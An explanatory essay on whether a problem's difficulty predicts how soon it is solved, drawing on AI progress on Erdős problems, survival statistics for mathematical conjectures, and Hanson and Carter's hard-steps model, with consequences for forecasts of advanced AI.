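# Does the difficulty of a problem predict how soon it is solved? Evidence and consequences for AI forecasts

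## What "hard" and "solved" mean

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a judgement of how hard it is to build. Two everyday arguments use that judgement to predict a date, and they reach opposite conclusions. One is that the problem is very hard, so the solution is far off. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, gave a scholarly version of this argument in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, and Myhrvold thought this had important implications for AI.

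The other argument is that hard problems have recently been solved quickly, so the rest will be too. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, seems to act on it. He has solved a few dozen of the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century, but he has now stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point ..." he says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

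Both arguments assume that a problem's difficulty determines, at least roughly, when someone solves it. Anyone who doubts this can agree that advanced AI is extremely hard to build and still have no idea whether it is five or fifty years away. People use "hard" and "solved" loosely, so testing the assumption against evidence first requires defining both words.

### Five measures of difficulty

Difficulty in its plain sense is the total effort it takes to solve a problem, including everyone's failed attempts. One example is the sensitivity conjecture, which concerns functions that turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or no, and how much the answer can depend on flipping one digit. Hao Huang of Emory University proved it in 2019. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Aaronson estimated that the field's combined search for a proof added up to "years or decades".

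The chance of success per attempt is a different quantity, and it is defined only for a given solver and budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved Erdős conjectures, capped at $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%. If every conjecture had the same chance of success per attempt and the attempts were independent, each would take about 34 attempts on average, at a cost of about $10,000. But the chances almost certainly differ, and the 3% could just as well come from a couple of conjectures the model can settle and dozens on which it would fail every time.

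Working time is the number of hours a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled people to estimate it for 170 tasks, as a yardstick for AI models. Any estimate has to specify who does the work. For example, the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions a proposal to use a large team's calendar time instead of the time one person would need alone.

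Another sign of difficulty is reputation, which includes prizes, the fame of the people who failed, and how long the problem has been open. Erdős offered $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands for those he thought important or difficult, so his prizes reflect both importance and difficulty. His unit distance problem, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, had a big reputation. He posed it in 1946, and his conjecture stood until an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026.

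A problem's age is the least reliable part of its reputation for difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that many of the easier Erdős problems never got any serious study, so a problem may have been on the list for fifty years because nobody really tried to solve it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of mathematics papers that made substantive use of AI, includes reported solutions to problems from 1943 and 1974, and 36 of its 717 records of open problems concern problems posed in 2026.

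The machine success rate is the share of a set of tasks that AI systems complete. In the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems they had solved but not yet published, four AI systems produced at least one passing answer on 7 of 10 problems. This rate depends as much on which AI systems were available that month as on the problems. On the 68 Erdős conjectures, for example, the four models other than Astra all scored zero.

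*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of measuring AI by human working time, gives an example against using one of these as a substitute for the others. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. It makes no sense to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard, and better estimates of the years wouldn't change that.

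A software port and a short proof illustrate the trouble. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted until 2026 of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language whose compiler catches many memory errors. He judged that a rewrite would take a small team of engineers a full year (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The job was large but routine, since every Zig file needed a Rust counterpart and the existing tests would show whether the copy behaved like the original. Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture is about a page and a half long, and Aaronson read and understood it in half an hour.

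The port was harder than the conjecture if we measure difficulty by working time. Nobody logged Huang's hours, but he worked on the conjecture between other papers from late 2012 to mid-2019, and his hours can hardly match a whole team's year. But each attempt at the conjecture was less likely to succeed. A competent team with a year to spend would probably have finished the port, while many of the best people in the conjecture's field failed to prove it, some after months of work. Huang also failed repeatedly until he thought of switching the signs of some numbers in a matrix while writing a grant proposal in a Madrid hotel. The two problems may not be far apart in total effort.

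In May 2026 Sumner, who works at Anthropic, did the port in 11 days with a pre-release Claude model. A year of routine work takes less time when workers become faster and cheaper. It is much less clear whether they would also find a missing idea sooner, and a forecaster who calls both jobs "hard" hides this difference.

### Before and after the solution

Forecasters can only use what they know when they make the forecast. They can't use total effort, because it is known only once the problem is solved. As one commenter wrote under *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, "You don't know how hard a problem is until you've solved it." They can't use the chance of success per try either, unless some tries have already succeeded. Machine success rates are more useful for tasks that people can already do. But every problem that no machine has solved scores zero, so these rates can't rank the problems a forecaster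 cares about.

That leaves reputation, estimates of working time, and experts' judgement of how far away a solution seems. Sumner's team-year was an estimate of this kind, for a rewrite that nobody had done by hand. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* calls for the same kind of estimate in general, based on how hard we would have thought the task was before starting it.

People often call a problem hard because it took a long time to solve, then cite it as evidence that hard problems take a long time. *The problem*, a forum post, raises this issue with two famous open questions: the Collatz conjecture, about a simple rule for generating number sequences, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Experts call both far out of reach, but the post suggests that "hard" might only mean that many people have tried and failed,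 in which case the word adds nothing to the record of failures. One reply argues that experts can estimate how distant the necessary tools feel from the tools they have. Such an estimate is useful because it can turn out to be wrong.

People sometimes wrongly infer from a problem's age that its proof will be long or deep. When Huang's paper, with its two-page proof, reached the computer scientist Claire Mathieu, she expected to understand nothing. She told Quanta Magazine (*Decades-Old Computer Science Conjecture Solved in Two Pages*, 2019) that she had thought a famous problem that had been around for thirty years probably had a proof that was either long and tedious or very deep.

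The 68 Erdős conjectures are a fairer test, because Bloom chose them in advance. In August 2026 he went through 652 open problems and picked those he thought were the most difficult and interesting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by October 29, 2026. So a problem that seems difficult may not be decades from a solution, but this doesn't show that Bloom ranked the problems badly. To judge that, we would need to know what share of the problems he passed over were solved in the same weeks.

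### What counts as solved

The same Erdős problems show that "solved" is also hard to define. Bloom runs the website that catalogues them, and a problem it labels "open" may already have been solved. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the label means in practice that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

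On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Erdős Problem 333. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A solution time computed from the Erdős problems website would have been 48 years too long. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that solved Problem 1089, though the paper's author hadn't known that it did.

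The same confusion affects success rates. A team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 conjectures labeled "open" and reported 13 results, four new solutions and nine old ones that had been forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700, or about 2%, is not a success rate, because the 13 results mix proving with searching the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 conjectures were in fact open.

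Partial solutions also make "solved" harder to define. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counts 93 of its 717 records as partially resolved. Software has to meet different criteria. Sumner's port had to pass Bun's own tests and then work for users. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which depends on Bun. This is good evidence that the new version was in everyday use.

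Solution time also depends on whether we count from the day someone poses a problem or from the first serious attempt. For the sensitivity conjecture, Aaronson counts from 1989 and Quanta Magazine from 1992, which gives a solution time of 30 or 27 years. Huang himself pursued the problem for less than seven years.

### Order, date and speed

"Difficulty predicts when problems get solved" can mean three things, each of which can be true or false separately. It may be a claim about order, that people solve easier problems before harder ones. It may be a claim about dates, that a given difficulty corresponds to a given number of years. Or it may be a claim about speed, that harder problems take longer once people seriously work on them.

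People can often predict the order in which problems will be solved without being able to predict the dates. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that humans built canoes before spaceships. That order was predictable, but knowing the date of the first canoe would have been little help in predicting the date of the first moon landing. Likewise, the essay argues that today's simple AI skills will probably come before transformative ones, but that the gap between them is unknown.

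A problem can stay open for forty years and still take very little work to solve, because no one may have worked on it in that time. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website brought them back. The solutions to these problems were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

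Problems at the other end never get started because nobody can see how to approach them. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* quotes Richard Hamming as saying that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they didn't have "an attack". Since nobody starts on these problems, we can't say how fast work on them goes.

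Both everyday arguments depend on the claim about dates, which is the strongest of the claims. Evidence that people solve easy problems first does not establish it. Evidence that harder projects take longer establishes it only if the forecaster also knows when the work will begin and how much of it there will be.

### How long an open problem stays open

In statistics, the hazard rate is the chance that a problem which is still unsolved gets solved in the next unit of time, such as a year. If the hazard rate is constant, the wait is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent doesn't affect how much longer the problem is likely to take. For example, if you throw a die until it shows a six, the chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six after twenty failures.

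Suppose there are 200 open problems, 100 easy and 100 hard. Each year, an easy problem that is still open has a 50% chance of being solved, and a hard one has a 10% chance. Each problem is memoryless, meaning that its chance of being solved in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has been open. A hard problem takes ten years on average, and if it is still open after five years, the average remaining wait is still ten years.

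The hazard rate for the whole collection falls over time, even though no problem gets harder, because the easy problems tend to be solved first. In the first year about 50 easy and 10 hard problems are solved, 60 out of 200, so the hazard rate is 30%. After five years about 3 easy and 59 hard problems remain, and the hazard rate for the sixth year is only 12%. A person who cannot tell the two kinds apart should still learn from the wait, because the chance that a surviving problem is hard has risen from 50% to 95%. One of the replies under *The problem* makes a similar argument, that a breakthrough is much more likely on the first day of work than on the thousandth because failure so far is evidence of a harder problem.

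A long wait for a solution can be evidence that a problem is hard, but only if people were trying to solve it. If nobody was, there were no failed attempts to learn from, which is why Tao's warning about neglected Erdős problems matters.

The example also shows a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some problems enter the data. Suppose a historian arrives after five years and studies only the hard problems that have been solved. There are about 41 of them, and they took 2.8 years on average, while the true average for hard problems is ten years. Because the data leave out the other 59 problems, which are still open, the historian would conclude that hard problems are solved quickly, even though every recorded date is correct.

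News of AI solving famous problems is similarly selective. Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom finalized their list of conjectures before running any model on it, and they count Astra's 66 failures along with its two successes.

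## How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has unusually good records of how long hard problems stay unsolved. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. For most famous conjectures, we know the year they were proposed and, if they have been resolved, the year someone proved or refuted them. Since 2010, three groups have used such dates to estimate how quickly conjectures are resolved. None of the groups measured difficulty, so any effect it has can only be inferred from the shape of the curve of resolutions over time.

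### Three estimates

In December 2010 Arbesman and Courtland wrote in New Scientist that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They took 18 solved mathematical problems and calculated what share were solved within a given number of years. P versus NP is usually dated from 1971, when Steve Cook stated it precisely, so the forecast implies that about half of such problems are solved within 53 years. Lipton (2019) notes in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* that the forecast used only the problem's prominence and age and required no special insight into P versus NP.

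One reader objected on the magazine's website that the method looked only at solved problems. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to improve on this with a larger set that included open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 that they couldn't date. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

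They also had to account for growth of about 2% a year in the number of new conjectures, which distorts the recorded waits. At that rate, about half of all conjectures ever stated are less than 35 years old, and none of those can have taken longer than that to solve, however hard they are. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures with short and medium waits, so they removed every wait under 20 years, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. They then simulated lists with the same 2% growth and looked for a distribution of waits that reproduced the real list.

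A constant hazard rate of 1% a year, which implies an average wait of 100 years, fit the data about as well as anything else. Hisano and Sornette claim only that they "cannot really reject" this model. They say there are too few data, and mathematics has changed too much, to draw a meaningful conclusion. They gave the journal version a more cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

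The third estimate comes from AI Impacts, a project that studies questions relevant to AI forecasting. Its researchers listed conjectures they found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked in 2020 which had been resolved. Bergal (2020) reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open halves about every 117 years.

To include the open conjectures, the researchers used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for estimating how long things last when some of them haven't ended yet. Suppose ten conjectures are all open until age 10, when one is solved, so nine-tenths stay open past that age. Three more are only 20 years old and still open. They count as open up to age 20 and then leave the calculation, because nobody knows how much longer they will stay open. If one of the remaining six is solved at age 30, five-sixths stay open past that age. The estimated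 share still open after 30 years is therefore 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%. Averaging only the two solved conjectures would give a wait of 20 years and leave out the other eight.

The table gives the three results in the same units so that they are easier to compare. It assumes a constant hazard rate throughout, which Arbesman and Courtland did not claim.

| Study | Data | Hazard rate | Half-life | Chance of a solution within 53 years |
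|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 18 solved problems | 1.3% a year | 53 years | 50% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 60 solved and 84 open conjectures | 1.0% a year | 69 years | 41% |
| Bergal | Solved and open conjectures from Wikipedia | 0.6% a year | 117 years | 27% |

### Why 2024 settled so little

P versus NP was still open in December 2026. That month, Computational Complexity's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) told anyone expecting AI to settle it soon "don't hold your breath", even though Anthropic and OpenAI had released claimed proofs of an algebraic analogue the month before. Aaronson (2026) describes those claimed proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

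The 2010 forecast put the chance of a solution by 2024 at about one half, so the lack of one is little evidence against it. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which means they considered the actual outcome somewhat more likely than not. The two forecasts are too close for a single outcome to show which was better.

Hisano and Sornette say they got the 41% by combining the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation. A constant 1% rate alone gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971 to 2024, and 41 of those years had already passed without a proof when they wrote. If the hazard rate is constant, only the remaining 12 years count, which gives about 11%. Bergal's rate would give 7%.

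In 2012, the two rates implied an 11% and a 7% chance of a solution by 2024, so both made it very likely that there would be none. By 2024, someone who had trusted the rates equally in 2012 should have moved from 50:50 to about 51:49 in favor of the slower one.

The 41% also depends on the starting date. Lipton mentions a 1956 letter to John von Neumann in which Kurt Gödel already raised the question. The same calculation gives 49% if it starts from 1956.

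### Why the rates differ

Arbesman and Courtland's rate is the fastest of the three, as expected from a list with no open problems. A newer list shows how large this selection effect can be. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and leaves out those still open or disproved. Of the 52 with proofs dated between 1962 and 2011, half took 30 years or less to prove. Thirty years is less than half of Hisano and Sornette's half-life and about a quarter of Bergal's.

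It is harder to explain why Hisano and Sornette's rate is nearly twice Bergal's, since both lists come from Wikipedia and include open conjectures. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference. If the hazard rate were constant, 42 solved conjectures would determine it to within roughly 30% either way, so a true rate of 0.6% would be a little too low to produce an estimate of 1%.

The methods differ in ways that could matter more. Hisano and Sornette threw out the short waits and modeled the growth in new conjectures, while Bergal describes neither step. AI Impacts also fitted its curve with a spreadsheet function that gives every point on the curve the same weight. The points at ages of several hundred years rest on a handful of conjectures, and if those few are unusually hard, they drag the fitted rate down for everything else. (The last point, at 750 years, had to go because no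 conjecture was still open there and the function can't take the logarithm of zero.)

### What a constant rate would mean

A constant solution rate for conjectures as a group would not show that difficulty makes no difference, even though old conjectures would be solved as readily as new ones. As the earlier example of 200 problems showed, a mixed pool's hazard rate falls as the easy problems are solved, so a constant rate may mean that something else is offsetting that fall.

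If half the conjectures in a pool are easy, with a 5% chance each of being resolved in any year, and half are hard, with a 0.2% chance, the average rate starts at 2.6% a year. After 50 years, about 8% of the easy conjectures and 90% of the hard ones are still open, so the average rate has dropped to about 0.6%. A forecaster who saw half the pool resolved in those 50 years and assumed a constant rate would expect half of the rest to be resolved in the next 50, but only about 16% would be.

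If the observed rate at which conjectures are solved is steady, either the conjectures are about equally difficult, or growing effort has made up for the easy ones being solved first.

Conjectures could differ threefold in their yearly chance of being solved, and the data would hardly show it. Suppose half of them have a 1.5% chance each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average chance among those still open starts at 1% and is still almost 0.9% after 50 years. Nobody could distinguish that from a constant 1% with 60 solved conjectures.

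The data don't establish that the rate is steady. Hisano and Sornette also tried a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and it fitted about as well as the constant rate. With the values they report, the lognormal's hazard rate peaks at 1.2% a year when a conjecture is about 25 years old, then falls to 0.85% at 100 years and 0.6% at 200. A mix of easier and harder conjectures would produce a decline like that. Curves that behave like a constant rate at long waits fitted slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant.

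A few very old conjectures are hard to explain if every conjecture has the same chance of being solved each year. Lipton's example is the honeycomb conjecture, which says that a grid of regular hexagons divides a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. It was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If a given conjecture had a 1% chance of being solved each year, its chance of staying open for 2,000 years would be about one in 500 million. The honeycomb conjecture's yearly chance must have been far lower for most of that time, though this could be because the problem was hard or because hardly anyone was working on it.

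Lipton also compares the constant rate with a different rule of thumb, under which a conjecture seen at a random moment in its life has a 75% chance of staying open for at least another third of its present age. For a conjecture that is 87 years old, a constant rate of 1% a year gives nearly the same chance. The gap widens at older ages. For a conjecture that has been open for 200 years, the rule gives a 67% chance that it lasts another century, while the constant rate gives 37%.

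Lipton concludes that at least one of the two arguments must be flawed. Differences in difficulty could explain the conflict, since the rate at which the remaining conjectures are solved would then keep falling. But the rule of thumb doesn't measure difficulty either, and few people first hear about a conjecture at a random point in the time it stays open.

Growing effort could have hidden a fall in the rate at which conjectures are solved, but a large difference in difficulty would be hard to hide. In the pool with rates of 5% and 0.2%, almost everything left would eventually be hard. To keep the pooled rate at 2.6% for 50 years, mathematicians would by the end have to solve each hard conjecture at 13 times the original rate. Hisano and Sornette use world population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, and at their fitted growth rate of 1.8% a year, population grows only about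 2.5-fold in 50 years. They think the number of mathematicians has grown faster than that, and better tools help too, but a thirteenfold increase still seems unlikely. A smaller difference in difficulty would take much less extra effort to hide.

Kang and colleagues found no significant change between 1960 and recent years in how long proved conjectures had taken to prove, and took this as a sign that knowledge grows at a steady pace. But the result could mean either that having more mathematicians made little difference, or that they sped up proofs while the remaining conjectures got harder. The test also used only 32 yearly averages, all from proved conjectures.

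### The conjectures that nobody recorded

Both larger studies depend on what Wikipedia's editors thought worth listing. Hisano and Sornette suspect that the list badly undercounts conjectures that stayed open for between a few years and a few decades, because a conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting attempts to solve it or by being important to mathematics. A 2019 column in Quanta Magazine even suggests that if someone proves a conjecture within a few months, whoever posed it should perhaps have thought about it longer before announcing it.

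If a pool mixes easy and hard conjectures, its hazard rate should drop fastest in the first couple of decades, which are the years with the worst data. Hisano and Sornette then discarded the short waits they did have. Their constant rate describes conjectures that had already been open for 20 years, and it would look much the same if many easier ones had been solved sooner.

Bergal lists several biases, which may work in opposite directions. Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved them, which makes solutions look faster. Especially hard conjectures may also be more notable, which makes solutions look slower. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Bergal therefore says the half-life applies to conjectures that people remember as notable, and suggests that it could inform a first guess about how long theoretical problems in AI will stay open, if those resemble mathematical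 ones. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later used the data in a forecast of advanced AI.

New Scientist published another objection in February 2011, in a letter from Bolton. Bolton argued that using a single distribution of waiting times means assuming that the process behind it stays the same, although there are now far more mathematicians than a century ago, with better tools. Hisano and Sornette largely accepted this. In their data, the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year and the number of solutions by 3.5%.

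### Ratings made in advance

A direct test would need a difficulty rating for each conjecture, made before anyone solved it, and the dates it was posed and solved. No published dataset seems to combine these for many conjectures.

Erdős's prizes come closest to a rating of expected difficulty. According to *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later* (2013), he liked to measure the expected difficulty of a problem in dollars. *90+ years of the Scottish Book* (2026) describes his own scale, which ran from $25 for relatively simple problems to $10,000 for particularly difficult ones. In principle, someone could group his problems by prize and draw a Kaplan-Meier curve for each group. If difficulty predicts solution time, problems with larger prizes should stay open longer.

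The result would be hard to interpret, however. A large prize reflects a problem's importance as well as its difficulty. It also attracts people to work on the problem, so problems with large prizes might be solved sooner than their difficulty alone would suggest. Neglected problems and forgotten solutions would distort the curves too. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the problems vary hugely in how much effort people have put into them. A fair test would need a record of that effort, which nobody has made.

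Other ratings can't yet show whether difficulty predicts how soon a conjecture is solved. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) gives hardness scores to 18 well-known conjectures in number theory, chosen because they were unsolved, so there were no solution times to compare with the scores. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares an AI model's confidence on 100 conjectures with whether it solved them, and counts nine as solved. This tests whether a model can predict its own success, but doesn't measure how many years a conjecture takes to solve.

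Individual experts have also guessed when conjectures would be proved. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls his guesses about the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which he counts as right. In January 2026 he was thinking it would take another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came seven months later.

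The Riemann hypothesis, about where a certain function equals zero, probably had the strongest reputation as the hardest open problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a claimed proof by Anthropic models, 167 years after Riemann posed it. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, about 19% of conjectures would stay open that long, and at Bergal's, about 37%. If the proof holds, the hypothesis stayed open for a long but fairly ordinary time despite its reputation.

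Any comparison made now would also have to separate problems solved before AI systems joined in from those solved after. At the end of October 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* counted 685 open problems among the 1,105 on the Erdős website, which leaves 420 solved. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 576 resolved out of 1,221 on October 17, 2026. Even if all 116 added problems were already solved when they were added, at least 40 of the 685 would have gone from open to resolved in under a year. Some of those changes came from someone rediscovering an old solution, but a rate of 1% a year would have produced about seven.

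## Why the time a solved problem took can hide its difficulty

The historian in the earlier example looked only at hard problems that someone had solved within five years. Each had a 10% chance of being solved in any year, and the solved ones had taken 2.8 years on average. If the problems had been a hundred times harder, with a 0.1% chance a year, any solved within five years would have taken 3.0 years on average. The historian could hardly tell the two cases apart by these times, even though the average wait across all the problems is ten years in the first case and a thousand in the second. Counting the solutions would show the difference, since out of 100 problems about 41 would be solved within five years in the first case and probably none in the second.

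Brandon Carter, an astrophysicist at the Paris Observatory, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out what happens when several hard steps must happen in order before a deadline. Both were thinking about the evolution of life on Earth. Difficulty does affect how long things take, though people sometimes misread their result as showing that it doesn't.

### Five locks and one hour

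In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials of ten numbers each, and the expected times to open them run from 0.01 to 100 hours. The picker doesn't keep track of failed combinations, so each lock has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of opening it on the next try stays the same however long the picker has been trying.

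Only about one run in 10,000 ends with all five locks open. The third column of the table gives Hanson's average times for those runs. The last column gives the chance of opening each lock within the hour if someone works only on that lock.

| Lock | Expected time | Average time in successful runs | Chance of opening it alone in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours | Over 99.9% |
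| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours | 63% |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours | 10% |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours | 1% |

In successful runs, the easiest locks take roughly their usual time. The two hardest take about 14 minutes each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and about 14 minutes are left at the end. A sixth dial on the hardest lock would raise its expected time to 1,000 hours. That lock would still take about 14 minutes in successful runs, but only a tenth as many runs would succeed.

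### Where the 14 minutes come from

Considered alone, the 100-hour lock has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of opening in the first minute. Its chance of opening in the last minute of the hour is nearly the same, because it is 99% likely to be still closed by then. So if all we know is that the lock opened within the hour, every minute is about equally likely, and the average opening time is about 30 minutes. The average is the same for a 1,000-hour lock that opened within the hour, because its chance of opening is about ten times smaller in every minute, which leaves the minutes about equally likely.

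Suppose n steps must be completed in order within a window of length T. Step i has an expected time τᵢ, which is far longer than T. The probability that it takes a time close to t is proportional to (1/τᵢ) × e^(−t/τᵢ). Since t can't exceed T, the exponential is close to 1, so the probability is roughly proportional to 1/τᵢ, whatever t is.

Multiplying these for all n steps gives the probability of any particular schedule, which doesn't depend on how long each step takes. So every way of fitting the steps into the window is about equally likely. A schedule in which the hardest step takes ten minutes and another takes twenty is about as likely as one with those times swapped.

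The n durations and the time left over must add up to T. These n + 1 pieces are interchangeable, so each averages T/(n + 1). Adding up all the possible schedules gives the chance of finishing within T, which is about Tⁿ/(n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ). Difficulty matters here, because making any step ten times harder makes success ten times less likely.

If the 10-hour and 100-hour locks were the only ones, about one run in 2,000 would succeed, and a successful picker would spend about 20 minutes on each lock and have 20 minutes left. Hanson's example also includes three easier locks, which take a total of 0.28 hours on average in successful runs. The two hard locks and the leftover time split the other 0.72 hours about equally, so each gets about 0.24 hours.

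These are averages, and single runs vary widely. Hanson gives a standard deviation of at least 76% of the mean, so one hard step can easily take three times as long as another without being any harder.

Whether a step counts as hard depends on the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with only a dozen.

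### Looking back and looking forward

The result applies when we look back at a series of steps that all finished before a deadline. If the steps were hard relative to the time available, how long each one took is a poor guide to which were harder.

A harder step is less likely to be completed by any given time t, because the chance of completing it is 1 − e^(−t/τ) and τ is larger for harder steps. Someone with an hour has about a 10% chance of opening the 10-hour lock and a 1% chance of opening the 100-hour lock, even though both take about half an hour on average when they do open within the hour.

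Hanson wrote that a hard step's average duration "is unrelated to how hard that step is!", but he meant only cases where someone completes all the steps in time. The wiki article *Great Filter* has a similar sentence about the time a step takes, but mentions the deadline only in the lock example that follows. A reader who remembers the sentence without the deadline could conclude that hard problems get solved as soon as easy ones.

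Other people make the opposite mistake and take speed as proof that a step was easy. Hanson (1996), in an early excerpt from *The Great Filter*, described the puzzle behind this mistake, which is why a step would happen so quickly if it is so improbable. *A Lonely Universe*, an essay on the rarity of life, restates a 2002 argument that the faster life began on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, explain Hanson's result correctly but later suggest that, because photosynthesis evolved early, it may not have been so tricky.

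A quick solution is some evidence that a problem was easy. Suppose the origin of life was the first of five hard steps in a window of 6 billion years. Among histories in which all five steps were completed in time, the first would be over within half a billion years about 35% of the time. An easy origin would almost always be that quick, so life's early start favors an easy origin over a hard one by a factor of about three. That evidence needn't change the mind of someone with good reasons to think the origin was hard. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, likewise argues that life's early start need not mean its origin was easy.

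### Evolution's timetable

Carter (1983) noted in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization on Earth, and that the Sun can keep conditions favorable for about 10 billion. These times are of similar size, but nothing directly connects them. Carter therefore thought the typical time for intelligence to evolve was probably either much shorter than the Sun's lifetime or much longer.

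If intelligent life typically took much less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, we should have appeared early. If it typically took much longer, most habitable planets would never produce it, and the few that did would usually do so after a sizable part of the available time, as happened here. Carter concluded that civilizations like ours are very rare, and that our history included at least one hard step but probably no more than two.

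Carter could estimate the number of hard steps because the time left after the last one has the same average length as a hard step. If half the window is left, one hard step is a good guess. Later climate studies suggested that Earth would stay habitable for only about another billion years out of 6 billion, and in 2007 Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight. Watson (2008) extended the model, and his best guess was about four. Hanson's later blog post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* uses an estimate of 1.75 to 3.25 billion remaining years, which lowers the number to one or two. The number is still unsettled because nobody knows precisely enough how long Earth will stay habitable.

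### From evolution to engineers

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, apply this model to an argument for expecting AI soon. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it can't be extremely hard for evolution. If that's true, human-level machine intelligence can't be extremely hard for engineers to build, so they will probably build it before long.

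The last step assumes a link between difficulty and date, which Shulman and Bostrom accept without testing. They concentrate on the claim that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. Our own existence doesn't establish that claim, because even if intelligence evolved on only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000, everyone able to ask how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had.

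Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that we exist. The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, so it strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the fossil record. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who do exist. If those observers include all evolved intelligent beings and no others, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, and we need other evidence to judge that.

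The timetable is one source of such evidence. Suppose 1.1 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, so 80% of the window has passed. If intelligence needed seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets that ever produced it would have done so this early. If it needed a hundred, the share would be about one in 5 billion. We can therefore rule out histories in which extraordinary luck sped up evolution at hundreds of points.

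Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably at most one hard step has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last came just before we appeared, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years is under 1%.

This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. A single step could account for the entire odds of one in 10^1000, and by Carter and Hanson's result, we couldn't tell from how long it took. So learning that the transition from ape to human intelligence contained at most one hard step gives engineers little reason to think it was easy.

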